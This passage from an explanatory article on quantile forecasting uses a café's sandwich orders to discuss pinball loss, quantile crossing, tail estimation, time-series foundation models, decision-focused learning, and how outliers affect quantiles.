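Suppose a day with demand for 40 sandwiches is paired with τ = 0.3, and the network predicts 22. The loss is 0.3 × 18 = 5.4. On the next pass, the same day may be paired with τ = 0.9, and if the network now predicts 35, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Training never supplies the correct quantile at either level. But for any fixed input and level, the quantile is the prediction with the lowest expected loss, so a network flexible enough to treat every level separately lowers its total loss by predicting every quantile correctly.

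When the price of salmon changes, the café only has to call the network with a different τ. The method also makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it can represent a long tail or the kiosk's two peaks. It does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz estimated that separately, with a set of small networks trained to return zero for everything in the training data. A result far from zero suggests an unfamiliar input.

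They tested the quantile method by using it to predict 95% intervals on eight small public data sets from the standard UCI repository. The data sets cover subjects such as concrete strength, power plant output and wine quality. They compared the method with five others and repeated everything with 20 random seeds. For each method, they kept only the models whose intervals contained between 92.5% and 97.5% of outcomes on validation data, then measured coverage and average width on test data.

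| Method | How it makes an interval | Data sets with an acceptable model |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous quantile regression | Pinball loss at random levels | 8 of 8 |
| Conditional Gaussian | Network predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve | 8 of 8 |
| Quantile forest | Outcomes of similar past cases, found by decision trees | 6 of 8 |
| Quality-driven | Network trained directly on coverage and width | 5 of 8 |
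| Dropout | Repeated predictions with parts of the network switched off | 4 of 8 |
| Gradient boosting | Decision trees trained with pinball loss | 3 of 8 |

Test coverage ranged from 93% to 96% for the plain bell curve and from 92% to 95% for the quantile method. The quantile method's intervals were narrower on five data sets, the bell curve's were narrower on two, and the two methods tied on one. Some of these differences were tiny compared with the variation between seeds. The quantile method's clearest gain was on Boston house prices, where its intervals had an average width of 0.36 and the bell curve's had an average width of 0.55.

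So the experiment, now several years old, is weak evidence that a 95% interval needs a flexible distribution. It couldn't show the method's main advantage, because a 95% interval uses only the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. A bell curve can get those two roughly right and still be wrong about the 0.8 quantile that the café needs.

### Quantile crossing

Pinball loss treats each level separately, and nothing in it forces the 0.9 quantile to be higher than the median. Suppose the café fits two straight lines to demand for iced coffee, with t for the temperature in degrees Celsius:

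- median = 10 + t
- 0.9 quantile = 28 + 0.4 × t

At 20 degrees the predicted median is 30 and the 0.9 quantile is 36. At 30 degrees both are 40. At 35 degrees the median is 45 and the 0.9 quantile is 42. These last predictions imply that demand has a 90% chance of being 42 or less but only a 50% chance of being 45 or less, which is impossible. Statisticians call this *quantile crossing*. It tends to occur where data are scarce, because each line has its own estimation errors there. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) shows it in school test results, where separately fitted quantiles crossed for pupils whose earlier scores were near the top of the scale.

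Training one network on all quantile levels makes crossing rarer. In an example with ten inputs, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found far less crossing with joint training than when they estimated the levels separately. A network's output usually changes smoothly with τ, so neighbouring levels tend to err in the same direction. Guaranteeing that the quantiles don't cross requires one of three further steps.

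The simplest way to fix crossed quantiles is to sort the network's predictions. At 35 degrees, the median becomes 42 and the 0.9 quantile becomes 45. Khwaja and colleagues do this in Toto 2.0. Sorting can't increase the total pinball loss. If two levels differ by d and their predictions have crossed by c, swapping them lowers the sum of their losses by d × c, whatever the outcome. Here the reduction is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If demand is 50, the sum falls from 2.5 + 7.2 = 9.7 to 4.0 + 4.5 = 8.5.

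The objection to sorting is that it removes crossings without fixing their cause. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* argues that substantial crossing means the model has failed to capture how the distribution changes with the inputs. Sorting puts the predictions in a valid order, but 42 and 45 may both be poor estimates for a hot day.

**Penalties and constraints.** A modeller can instead add a term to the training loss that grows whenever a lower level's prediction exceeds a higher level's. This would pull the lines above towards each other's data. A mild penalty makes crossing less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it works only at inputs like those in the training data. The PyTorch framework enforces the order as a strict constraint during training, and its plots of the school results show no crossing.

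**Outputs that can only increase.** The third approach builds the order of the quantiles into the network. The model of Meyer and colleagues predicts the lowest quantile directly and each higher quantile as an increment on the one below. It computes each increment by passing a raw output r through log(1 + eʳ), which is always positive, so even a raw output of −5 becomes an increment of about 0.007.

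Joining such points with straight lines gives a *piecewise-linear quantile function*, which never decreases and has a value at every level between its end points. If the 0.75 quantile is 25 and the 0.9 quantile is 34, the 0.8 quantile is 28, a third of the way between them. A network can also learn where to place the joints and how steep to make each segment, provided it can't produce a negative slope.

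Guaranteeing that quantiles never cross may reduce accuracy. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) compared several designs on three synthetic data sets, training 100 networks of each design. Building each quantile by adding an increment to the one below prevented crossings, but the predicted distributions tended to be worse than those of networks that output quantiles directly, possibly because an error in a low quantile carries over into all the ones above it. These were small networks, and large forecasting models use both approaches, so sorting the outputs is a sensible default when crossings are rare.

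### Why the far tails are hard to learn

A café that wants a 99% service level needs the 0.99 quantile, where every method is weakest because so few observations lie above it. In 400 days of records, only about four days should.

The bagel baker's demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. If it follows a bell curve, 400 days of sales are enough to estimate the median with a standard error of about 5 bagels, and the 0.99 quantile with a standard error of about 15. Real demand often has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, which makes the estimate of the 0.99 quantile even less precise.

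A second problem with training on several levels at once is that a network minimising the average loss over all levels gains much more from improving the middle quantiles than the extreme ones. A median prediction that is 10 bagels off adds about 0.25 to the expected pinball loss at level 0.5, while a 0.99 quantile prediction that is 10 bagels off adds less than 0.02 at level 0.99, because so few outcomes lie near that quantile. Simultaneous quantile regression also draws its training levels at random, and only one in a hundred lies above 0.99.

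Many models avoid the problem by not training on the tails, and users may not notice. The five levels that Meyer and colleagues train on stop at 0.9, and their released software returns the 0.9 quantile when a user requests the 0.99 quantile. Across the 97 forecasting tasks of GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, only 89.3% of outcomes fell below these supposed 0.99 quantiles. A shop that stocked to them would expect to run out one day in a hundred but would run out about one day in nine.

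They also tried extending the distribution beyond the trained levels with an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles. If the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles are 25 and 34, such a curve puts the 0.99 quantile at about 57. This needed no new training and raised the coverage at the 0.99 level to 98.4%. The shape of the tail is still an assumption, and it could be wrong for a product with rare, enormous orders.

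### What current forecasting models output

Until recently, a company that wanted quantile forecasts had to train a model on its own records. A *time-series foundation model* is a large model pretrained on many time series, and it can forecast a new one without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these models into four types by how they represent uncertainty.

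| Type | What the model returns for each future step | Usual training loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density parameters | The centre, spread and similar settings of a chosen curve | Negative log-likelihood | Lag-Llama and Moirai 1 (2024), Toto 1.0 (2025) |
| Probabilities over bins | The chance that the value lands in each of many intervals | Cross-entropy | Chronos (2024), TabPFN-TS (2025) |
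| Fixed list of quantiles | One value per level | Pinball loss | Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai 2.0 (2025); Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3, t0 and Timestral (2026) |
| Sampled paths | Complete possible futures, drawn at random | Flow matching or diffusion | Sundial (2025) |

A model that predicts *density parameters* gives a complete distribution, including the tails, from a few numbers, but the result is only accurate if the chosen curve fits the data. Perez-Diaz and colleagues doubt that one family of curves can suit every kind of series, and note that fitting a bell curve to skewed data gives poor prediction intervals. Mixtures of several curves are more flexible but can be hard to train. Toto 1.0 used a mixture of Student-t curves, which have heavier tails than a bell curve. Khwaja and colleagues replaced the mixture with quantiles because it became numerically unstable as they scaled the model up,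 particularly when predictions were close to zero.

*Bins* make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the kiosk that sells either 10 or 40 sandwiches, a model can put half the probability in the bin around 10 and half in the bin around 40. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin upward gives the cumulative distribution, from which the quantiles can be read. The original Chronos treats each bin like a word and predicts the next one in the series, as a language model does. The width of the bins limits the precision of the quantiles.

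*Fixed quantiles* take the least compute to use, since the model returns all of them at once without sampling. The Chronos models switched to them from bins, and the Moirai and Toto models switched from density parameters. Meyer and colleagues see the field converging on this design.

*Sampled paths* capture how one day's sales relate to the next day's, which the other three do not. Suppose the kiosk has a 50% chance of selling 10 and a 50% chance of selling 40 on both Monday and Tuesday. If lectures always fall on both days or neither, the chance of selling more than 60 over the two days is 50%. If they always fall on exactly one of the days, it is zero. The daily quantiles are identical in both cases. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that forecasts for single steps can't determine the probability of an event that spans several steps. With sampled paths, a planner can count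 how many exceed 60. A quantile for each day is enough for a sandwich that spoils overnight, but planning stock that carries over also requires knowing how sales on different days are related.

Long forecasts have the same gap. Many quantile models predict a block of future steps in one pass, then treat that block as observed data when predicting the next. Toto 2.0 feeds back only its medians, which discards the uncertainty of the first block. Meyer and colleagues continue the series along five separate paths, one per quantile, and then merge the results. This preserves the uncertainty but takes more computation.

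### The levels on the list

A quantile model is reliable only near the levels it predicts, so buyers need to know which levels those are. Toto 2.0 and MacroCast predict the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. So does Google's TimesFM-3, which uses the median as its point forecast, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). Chronos-2 predicts 21 levels, including 0.01 and 0.99. PatchTST-FM, which *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) introduced as a deliberately plain design, has 99 outputs, according to *Chronicle* (2026).

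The benchmarks probably encourage the short lists of quantile levels, because a model gains nothing in their rankings by learning the 0.99 quantile. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, another popular test, score models at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and *It's TIME* (2026) used the same nine for the quantile models it evaluated.

This also complicates the comparison between types of output. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, Meyer and colleagues report scores of 0.456 for TimesFM-3, 0.517 for Toto 1.0, 0.544 for TabPFN-TS and 0.559 for Sundial. Lower is better, and a forecast that repeats the previous season's values scores 1. The quantile models are mostly newer, and their training loss is nearly the same as the benchmark's measure, so the gap can't all be due to the type of output.

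Mistral AI's Timestral, the newest model in the table, came out in October 2026 and took the lead on GIFT-Eval. *Timestral* (2026) explains why the training data matter so much for the predicted spread. A foundation model given a short history can't be sure what kind of process produced it. The quantiles that minimise pinball loss across all the training series therefore reflect the randomness of each process plus some epistemic uncertainty, which the quantiles of a single known distribution do not include.

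The width of the model's predicted ranges depends on which series it was trained on. Too many erratic series make the ranges too wide, even for a regular series, and too few make them too narrow. Mistral AI pretrained Timestral entirely on artificial series and added real ones afterwards, so its choice of artificial series affects how wide a range a café sees around tomorrow's demand.

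## Why not choose one quantile in advance?

Predicting many quantiles can seem unnecessary. The café loses $4 on each missed sale of the cheap sandwich and $1 on each leftover, so its critical ratio is 0.8. The owner could train a model with pinball loss at that level alone and make the number of sandwiches it predicts each morning, since no other quantile would change the order.

The plan is easy to run because nobody has to choose a quantile each morning. It is also easy to check, since demand should stay at or below the prediction on about 80% of days. The training loss tracks the café's costs, so lowering it on new days saves money.

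Predicting several levels with one model may also require a compromise between them. In the iced-coffee example, the median rose by one cup per degree and the 0.9 quantile by only 0.4. A model too simple to give each level its own slope would learn a slope in between, which fits neither level well.

### Training for the decision

Researchers call the general version of this plan *decision-focused learning*. It trains a model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions, instead of on the size of its errors. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between two routes. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other varies with a condition x, such as the weather. A driver only needs to know the value of x at which to switch routes, which was near 1. The straight line that fitted the cost data better put the switch at x = 4, while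 a line with a worse overall fit put it in the right place.

The alternative is to fit a complete probability distribution first, then work out the best decision from it. This requires assuming a shape for the distribution, which is its weakness. A model is *misspecified* if it doesn't allow the true shape. Suppose the café assumes a bell curve. The best-fitting curve has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, so its 0.8 quantile is about 38. Making 38 sandwiches costs $24.50 a day, which is more than making 25 would cost. The best order, 30, costs $22.50. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because sandwich demand doesn't follow a bell curve.

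The café could keep the bell curve and choose its mean and standard deviation to minimise the cost of the resulting orders. A curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6 has a 0.8 quantile of 30, which brings the cost back to $22.50. This curve describes demand badly, but its 0.8 quantile is correct, and the order depends only on that quantile.

The ranking can reverse when the assumed shape is correct. A larger shop might have the same two costs and demand that follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best order then costs $28.00 a day on average. With 100 days of records, estimation error adds an average of about 29 cents a day if the shop estimates the 0.8 quantile directly, but only about 19 cents if it fits the bell curve first. All 100 days help estimate the curve's mean and spread, while the direct estimate depends mostly on days with demand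 near the 0.8 quantile.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, explain the reversal by splitting the extra cost of a decision into three parts. The first stays however much data there is, the second shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, and the third shrinks in inverse proportion to the number itself. Choosing the curve by its decision cost does at least as well as ordinary fitting on the first two parts. If the assumed shape is exactly right, those two parts vanish, and ordinary fitting does better on the third.

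Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, also consider a method that minimises cost on the data without assuming a curve. For the café, this means reading the 0.8 quantile off its records. When the misspecification is large compared with the noise in the data, this method has the lowest extra cost and ordinary curve fitting the highest. When it is small, the order reverses. When the two are of similar size, no method is always best. A shop will rarely know which case it is in, because it is usually hard to tell beforehand whether a demand model is well specified, as *Collective Wisdom* (2025) notes for the newsvendor problem. Liu adds that training on decision costs can be hard to compute when each decision requires solving a large optimisation problem. The newsvendor problem avoids this difficulty because its decision cost is a multiple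 of the pinball loss.

These results favour training on costs when the shape of demand is in doubt. They are much weaker evidence for predicting a single quantile, because cost-based training outperformed a method that fits a curve with an assumed shape. A network trained on many quantiles does not have to assume a shape. Its summed pinball loss amounts to the cost of many newsvendor decisions, one for each quantile level, so its training is also decision-focused, but for a range of costs.

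### When the costs change

Training the café's bell curve for one decision doesn't determine the rest of the curve. A curve with a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 1.2 also has a 0.8 quantile of 30, so it would lead to the same orders and the same training cost, even though it gives demand almost no chance of falling below 26.

If the café then switches to the smoked salmon filling, the right quantile level is 0.2. The tuned curve with a mean of 25 puts that quantile at 20 sandwiches, which costs $15.00 a day. The ordinary bell curve, which was worse for the cheap filling, puts it at about 12, which costs $14.00 a day.

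A model that returns only the 0.8 quantile does far worse. With the salmon filling, it still returns 30, which costs $37.50 a day. Ordering the mean would cost $23.75, so the model trained for a particular decision now does worse than one trained with no decision in mind.

Smaller changes do less damage. The table keeps the sandwich's demand the same and varies only the two costs.

| Missed sale | Leftover | Critical ratio | Best order | Daily cost at best order | Daily cost at 30 | Daily cost at the mean, 25 |
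|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | 0.80 | 30 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $23.75 |
| $2 | $1 | 0.67 | 25 | $14.25 | $15.50 | $14.25 |
| $1 | $1 | 0.50 | 20 | $9.00 | $12.00 | $9.50 |
| $1 | $2 | 0.33 | 20 | $11.00 | $20.50 | $14.25 |
| $1 | $4 | 0.20 | 15 | $12.50 | $37.50 | $23.75 |

If the margin falls from $4 to $2, the old order costs only 9% more than the best one. A shop whose margins move by a few cents can therefore keep the same quantile level, but one that runs promotions, marks down leftovers or changes suppliers may need a different level each week.

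Uncertain costs differ from changing costs, and they don't always call for more than one quantile. Suppose half of the café's days bring tourists, who will never return, and half bring regulars. Turning away a tourist loses the $1 margin on a salmon sandwich. Turning away a regular also loses $15 of future business, which makes the underage cost $16. A leftover always costs $4, and demand has the same distribution on both kinds of day.

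If the owner can't tell the days apart and the costs are unrelated to demand, only the average costs matter in choosing the best order. The expected cost of any order is the average underage cost times the expected shortage, plus the average overage cost times the expected surplus. The average underage cost is $8.50, so the critical ratio is 8.5 / 12.5 = 0.68 and the best order is 25, at $59.38 a day. Averaging the two critical ratios, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.5 and a worse order of 20, at $67.50 a day.

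If the owner can tell each morning who will come, the café should make 15 on tourist days and 30 on regular days, which lowers the average cost to $51.25. Saving that roughly $8 a day requires two quantiles of the same forecast. One quantile chosen in advance is enough when a cost stays unknown until after the order, but not when the owner learns it between choosing the quantile and ordering.

Costs also differ between products and between people. Differences between products are easier to handle, because a shop can train one model with a different quantile level for each product. Differences between people are harder, because several people often use the same forecast. Sajja, Manglik and colleagues (2020, *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail*) built a system to predict how much of each product's stock would sell in its first four weeks. They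 built it for an Indian fashion house whose designers, buyers and planners had competing goals.

They decided against quantile regression because it would need a model for every quantile a user might want, and managing them all could become "untenable". Instead they trained one model for the mean and a second for the squared error, then assumed a bell curve. These two models give an interval at any level, but the bell curve can put part of that interval outside the possible range. If the forecast is that 60% of the stock will sell, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 90% interval extends to 109%, which is more stock than the shop received. The simultaneous quantile regression of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz uses one model for all quantiles and doesn't assume a bell curve.

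### What a single number hides

At level 0.8, the café's model returns similar order sizes, 30 for the sandwich and 27 for the wrap, although demand for the sandwich varies far more. A manager who saw only these two numbers would have no reason to treat the products differently, for example by keeping spare ingredients ready for the sandwich.

The missing spread matters whenever the café has to depart from its best order. Suppose a supplier offers a discount worth $3 a day if the café makes at least 40 of the cheap sandwiches. By the area rule for wrong orders, going from 30 to 40 raises the cost by 5 × 0.05 × 10 = $2.50 a day, so the offer is worth taking. If the minimum were 50, the extra cost would be $2.50 + 5 × 0.15 × 10 = $10.00 a day, and the café should decline. The 0.8 quantile is 30 in both cases, so the café can't decide from it alone.

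*Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) treats this as a practical problem for ordering systems like those at Amazon, where Maggiar works. A model trained to output the best order quantity for each product doesn't give the cost of ordering a little more or less. Buyers need that cost to judge one-off discounts, minimum order quantities and storage limits. More training on the original task can't supply it, because any cost curve with its lowest point at the right quantity leads to the same orders.

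Maggiar keeps the ordering model unchanged and trains a second model to describe the cost of orders near the ones it recommends. During training, a random price or subsidy on each unit pushes the order away from its best value, and a simulation measures the cost of the new order. This is useful for a company that already has a system that recommends a single order quantity. In the newsvendor problem, a company starting from scratch can get the same information from the quantile function, which determines the whole cumulative distribution.

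### Two products and one fridge

Choosing a quantile in advance is even harder when several products share a limit, because the right level for one product then depends on all the others. Suppose the café loses $2 on each missed wrap sale and $2 on each leftover wrap, so the wrap's critical ratio is 0.5 and its best order is 25. Adding 30 cheap sandwiches brings the total to 55 items, but the fridge holds only 48.

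The standard solution is to charge each product an imaginary rent, λ, for every unit it puts in the fridge. Economists call λ a *shadow price*. The rent applies whether or not the unit sells, so it adds λ to the cost of one more sandwich:

(cu + co) × F(a) − cu + λ

The café should therefore keep adding units until F(a) reaches

(cu − λ) / (cu + co)

At a rent of λ = 1, the sandwich's quantile level falls from 0.8 to (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 and its order from 30 to 25. A product whose underage cost is no more than λ gets no space. The right rent is the lowest one, starting from zero, at which all the orders fit.

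| Rent λ | Sandwich level | Sandwich order | Wrap level | Wrap order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 0.80 | 30 | 0.500 | 25 | 55 |
| $0.50 | 0.70 | 25 | 0.375 | 25 | 50 |
| $1.00 | 0.60 | 25 | 0.250 | 23 | 48 |
| $1.50 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.125 | 23 | 43 |

At a rent of $1, the orders fill the fridge exactly. These smaller orders cost the café $3.25 a day more than the unlimited ones. Shrinking both orders by the same percentage, to 26 sandwiches and 22 wraps, would cost $5.00 more, and taking all seven units from the wraps would cost $12.00 more. Ordering fewer wraps is expensive because demand for them hardly varies, so almost every wrap below 23 is a lost sale.

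The owner can't work out λ from the sandwich alone. If the café added a popular salad, the rent would rise and the sandwich's quantile level would fall, even if the sandwich's price, ingredients and customers stayed the same. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) derives the general rule for many products under one limit. λ is zero if all the unrestricted orders fit, and otherwise takes whatever value makes the total just fit. A product that takes up twice as much space as another is charged twice the rent.

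The shadow price also shows what more space would be worth. If it is $1, one more fridge slot would save the café about $1 a day. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives the same interpretation for several limits at once, such as money and shelf space, each with its own price. Each added limit can also change the quantile levels.

Large retailers can build the price into the ordering model. In *Ready from Day 1* (2026), a central planner faces a limit on how much stock can arrive in each period and sends out one price per period. Each product's ordering model takes that price as an input and orders less when it is higher. The model still recommends a single order, but it has to train on a range of prices. A newsvendor model can get the same flexibility by taking the quantile level as an input, since λ affects the order only through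 that level.

Maggiar tested how much the second model, which describes costs, could recover for an ordering system trained without such prices. The test used 100,000 simulated products and a temporary storage charge. The table gives the average reward per period, after the charge, for three ways of ordering.

| Storage price | Ignoring the price | With the added cost model | From the demand distribution |
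|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,598 | 4,598 | 4,612 |
| 1 | 4,438 | 4,438 | 4,446 |
| 4 | 3,958 | 4,006 | 4,018 |
| 16 | 2,039 | 2,753 | 2,843 |

At a price of 16, the added model recovered about 89% of the possible gain, but at a price of 1 it recovered almost none. Orders calculated from the demand distribution were best throughout. The test favored these orders because the simulated demand followed a standard curve, the gamma distribution, which real demand may not. Even so, the added model only partly makes up for discarding the distribution.

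### Why daily quantiles don't add up to a weekly one

A full set of quantiles for each day solves the problems above, but it is not enough when an order has to last several days. Suppose a shop receives a delivery every four days. Daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each day's demand is independent of the others. The shop wants a 90% chance that its stock will last until the next delivery.

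The 0.9 quantile for one day is 100 + 1.2816 × 20 = 125.6, and four of these add up to 502.5. But the four-day total has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, because the variances of independent days add up and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum. Its 0.9 quantile is therefore 400 + 1.2816 × 40 = 451.3. A shop that adds daily quantiles orders 51 units too many and has a 99.5% chance of not running out, instead of the intended 90%.

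Demand is rarely high on every day of a period, just as it is rarely high at every site at once, so adding the daily quantiles gives too large a safety margin. Over n days, the sum gives a margin of n × 25.6 units, when the right margin is √n × 25.6, so the gap widens as the period gets longer. For a two-week order, adding gives a margin of about 359 units instead of 96.

The right answer depends on how the days are linked, which daily quantiles don't specify, as we saw with the kiosk's lecture days. All rows of the next table use the same four daily forecasts and assume that the four days follow a joint normal distribution.

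| Correlation between any two days | Standard deviation of the total | 0.9 quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 0 | 400.0 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 451.3 |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 481.1 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 502.5 |

In the top row, busy and quiet days cancel out exactly, so the total is always 400. In the bottom row, the days rise and fall together, the only case here where adding the quantiles is right. Assuming independence is risky too. If the correlation is really 0.5, as it might be in a heatwave that lasts all week, a shop that orders 451 has only a 79% chance of not running out before the next delivery.

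The simplest solution is to forecast the four-day total directly, with pinball loss at the right level. This works, but it fixes the length of the period in advance, just as a single-quantile model fixes the level, so a change to deliveries every five days would require another model. It also leaves fewer examples to train on, since 100 days of records contain only 25 non-overlapping four-day totals.

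A second option is to combine the daily quantiles with an assumption about how the days' demands are linked, called a *copula*. Each simulation draws a number between 0 and 1 for each day, looks up that day's quantile at the drawn level, and adds up the four demands. Drawing the numbers independently gives a 0.9 quantile of about 451 for the total, and using one number for all four days gives 502.5. A copula can also produce anything in between, but the strength of the link has to come from past data or judgment. *PathFM* (2026) compares a method that learns the links with the two extreme versions, which it applies to the quantiles that the forecasting model Chronos-2 predicts for solar power output.

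The remaining option is a model that generates sampled paths. A planner can draw 1,000 paths, add up the four days in each, sort the totals, and take the 900th. The planner could use the same paths for five days or fourteen. Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that converting daily quantiles into paths requires an extra assumption, while converting paths into daily quantiles does not. They list total demand over a week-long promotion among the quantities that can be calculated directly from paths.

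Generating paths takes more computing, though. A model that generates one day at a time has to run 2,800 times to produce 100 paths of 28 days. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) combines a copula with the forecasts from a single run. The resulting paths were competitive in quality with those generated step by step. Sampling each day separately from the same forecasts was just as fast but produced jagged paths with unrealistic links between days.

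Developers have mostly favoured speed and accuracy for single days. The Chronos models lost the ability to generate paths when they switched to quantiles, but Perez-Diaz and colleagues report that the switch made them more accurate and much faster. Meyer and colleagues list the lack of a joint distribution over days and series among the limitations of their own quantile model. Chen and Wang (2026) warn in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that sampling paths doesn't by itself make the links between days realistic, so a planner should compare the simulated totals with past ones.

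### A list of levels is also a choice made in advance

A model with nine outputs, for levels 0.1 to 0.9, is much more flexible than a model with one. It can handle most of the changes in this section, since the fridge and the salmon filling needed only levels between 0.2 and 0.8. For a level between two outputs, such as 0.68, the planner can usually interpolate.

A fixed list of quantiles is limited when the best quantile lies beyond its ends. If a product has the same bell curve as above, a missed sale costs $9.90 and a leftover costs 10 cents, its critical ratio is 0.99, and the best order of about 147 costs $5.33 a day. A shop using the list's highest quantile, 0.9, would order about 126 and pay $12.03 a day. Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise retraining in such cases rather than extending the predictions beyond the last level.

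The ends of the list also matter to people who want only an average. The mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels. The nine quantiles for the café's cheap sandwich, from 10 to 40, average 22.2, but mean demand is 25. The difference comes mostly from the rare day of 80 sandwiches, which lies above the 0.9 quantile. An accountant who budgeted from the average of the nine quantiles would underestimate demand by about 56 sandwiches over twenty days.

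A longer list of quantile levels helps, but a model that can return any level needs no list. Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026) take this approach at the Chinese delivery company Meituan in *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce*, with a network whose outputs form a continuous quantile function. Such a model can return the 0.99 quantile as easily as the 0.8 quantile, although the estimate at 0.99 is noisier.

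## What happens to robustness against outliers?

Statisticians valued median regression for its resistance to *outliers*, observations far from the rest, long before anyone fitted other quantiles. An outlier can be a mistake in the records or a real event, like the café's day of 80 sandwiches. Koenker attributes the resistance to quantiles being local. Demand on the days above the median can rise or fall without changing the median, as long as no day crosses it, whereas the mean depends on every value.

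The other quantiles are local too, but they tolerate fewer bad data points as the level approaches 0 or 1. High-margin products need forecasts at levels near 1.

### One typing error

Suppose someone enters the café's busiest day as 800 sandwiches instead of 80. The mean of the twenty days rises from 25 to 61, although customers asked for 40 or fewer on nineteen of those days. The median stays at 20 and the 0.8 quantile stays at 30, so the best order for the cheap sandwich doesn't change.

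The difference comes from the training losses, since under squared error a larger miss pulls harder on the prediction. At a prediction of 25, the true figure of 80 pulls upward by twice the error, 2 × 55 = 110, which balances the downward pull of the other nineteen days. The false 800 pulls upward by 2 × 775 = 1,550, so the prediction must rise to 61 before the pulls balance again.

Under pinball loss, each observation above the prediction pulls it up with weight τ, and each one below pulls it down with weight 1 − τ, regardless of distance. At level 0.8, the busiest day therefore pulls with a weight of 0.8 whether the record shows 80 or 800, as long as both values are above the prediction.

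Prendergast and Staudte (2015), in *When large n is not enough*, give a formula for how a small amount of contamination shifts a quantile. One false value among n observations moves the τ quantile up by about τ / (n × f(q)) if it lies above the quantile, and down by about (1 − τ) / (n × f(q)) if it lies below. The *density* at the quantile, f(q), measures how closely the observations are packed there. The false value's distance from the quantile does not appear in the formula.

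Adding one false day of 5,000 bagels to the bagel baker's 400 days of records, which average 500 bagels a day, raises the mean by about 11 bagels and the median by a quarter of a bagel. If the false figure is 50,000, the mean rises by 123 and the median still rises by a quarter. The 0.99 quantile rises by about 7 in both cases. This error is bounded, but it is nearly thirty times the median's.

### How the protection fades

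At the median, a day above the prediction pushes it up as hard as a day below pushes it down, so one ordinary day below the prediction offsets one false high day. Offsetting one false high day takes four ordinary days at level 0.8, nineteen at 0.95, and ninety-nine at 0.99. Once false high days make up more than a share 1 − τ of the record, the predicted quantile at level τ moves to their values.

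The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move it arbitrarily far. For a quantile it is

min(τ, 1 − τ)

A τ quantile breaks down when the share of false values reaches about 1 − τ if they are too high, or τ if they are too low. Its breakdown point is the smaller of these shares, which is 50% for the median, 20% for the 0.8 quantile, 5% for the 0.95 quantile and 1% for the 0.99 quantile. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, put the mean's breakdown point at 1/n, because a single value can shift it by any amount.

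The next table shows what happens to the café's estimates if someone records demand for 200 sandwiches instead of 20 on several days.

| Days entered as 200 | Mean | Median | 0.8 quantile | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 34 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 52 | 25 | 40 | 200 |
| 4 | 61 | 25 | 80 | 200 |
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 200 | 200 |

With twenty observations, two errors are enough to push the 0.95 quantile arbitrarily high. It takes five errors to do this to the 0.8 quantile and eleven to do it to the median. The 0.97 quantile is the largest observation, so the single day entered as 800 moves it from 80 to 800.

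Errors can badly distort a quantile even below its breakdown point. With four errors, the 0.8 quantile has not technically broken down, but it has risen from 30 to 80, the largest genuine figure in the record. A café that followed it would make almost three times as many sandwiches as it should.

False low values can distort the low quantiles in the same way. If the till is offline on four days and the record shows zero, the 0.2 quantile used to order the smoked salmon filling drops from 15 to 0. Prendergast and Staudte had this problem with incomes, because surveys often contain some zeros. When they mixed 5% zeros into simulated incomes, they reported no results involving the 0.05 quantile, because about half of its estimates would have been zero.

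When a method combines several quantile levels, outliers that distort one level can affect the others. Composite quantile regression estimates one set of effects from several levels, and *Robust Dual-Regularized Variable Selection under Outlier Contamination* (2026) favors using only the median because the outer levels can expose the combined estimate to contamination. A neural network whose quantiles share internal layers may have a similar weakness, although the cap on how far each data point can push the predictions limits it.

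### Extreme quantiles are imprecise even in clean data

With 400 clean days of bagel sales, the standard error was about 5 bagels for the median and 15 for the 0.99 quantile. Prendergast and Staudte give the large-sample variance behind such figures, whose square root is the standard error:

√(τ(1 − τ) / n) / f(q)

The numerator shrinks towards the extremes, but the density f(q) in the denominator shrinks much faster, so estimates of extreme quantiles are less precise. The table gives the standard error as a multiple of σ/√n, the standard error of the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. The last column uses the double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve.

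| Estimate | Bell curve | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.71 |
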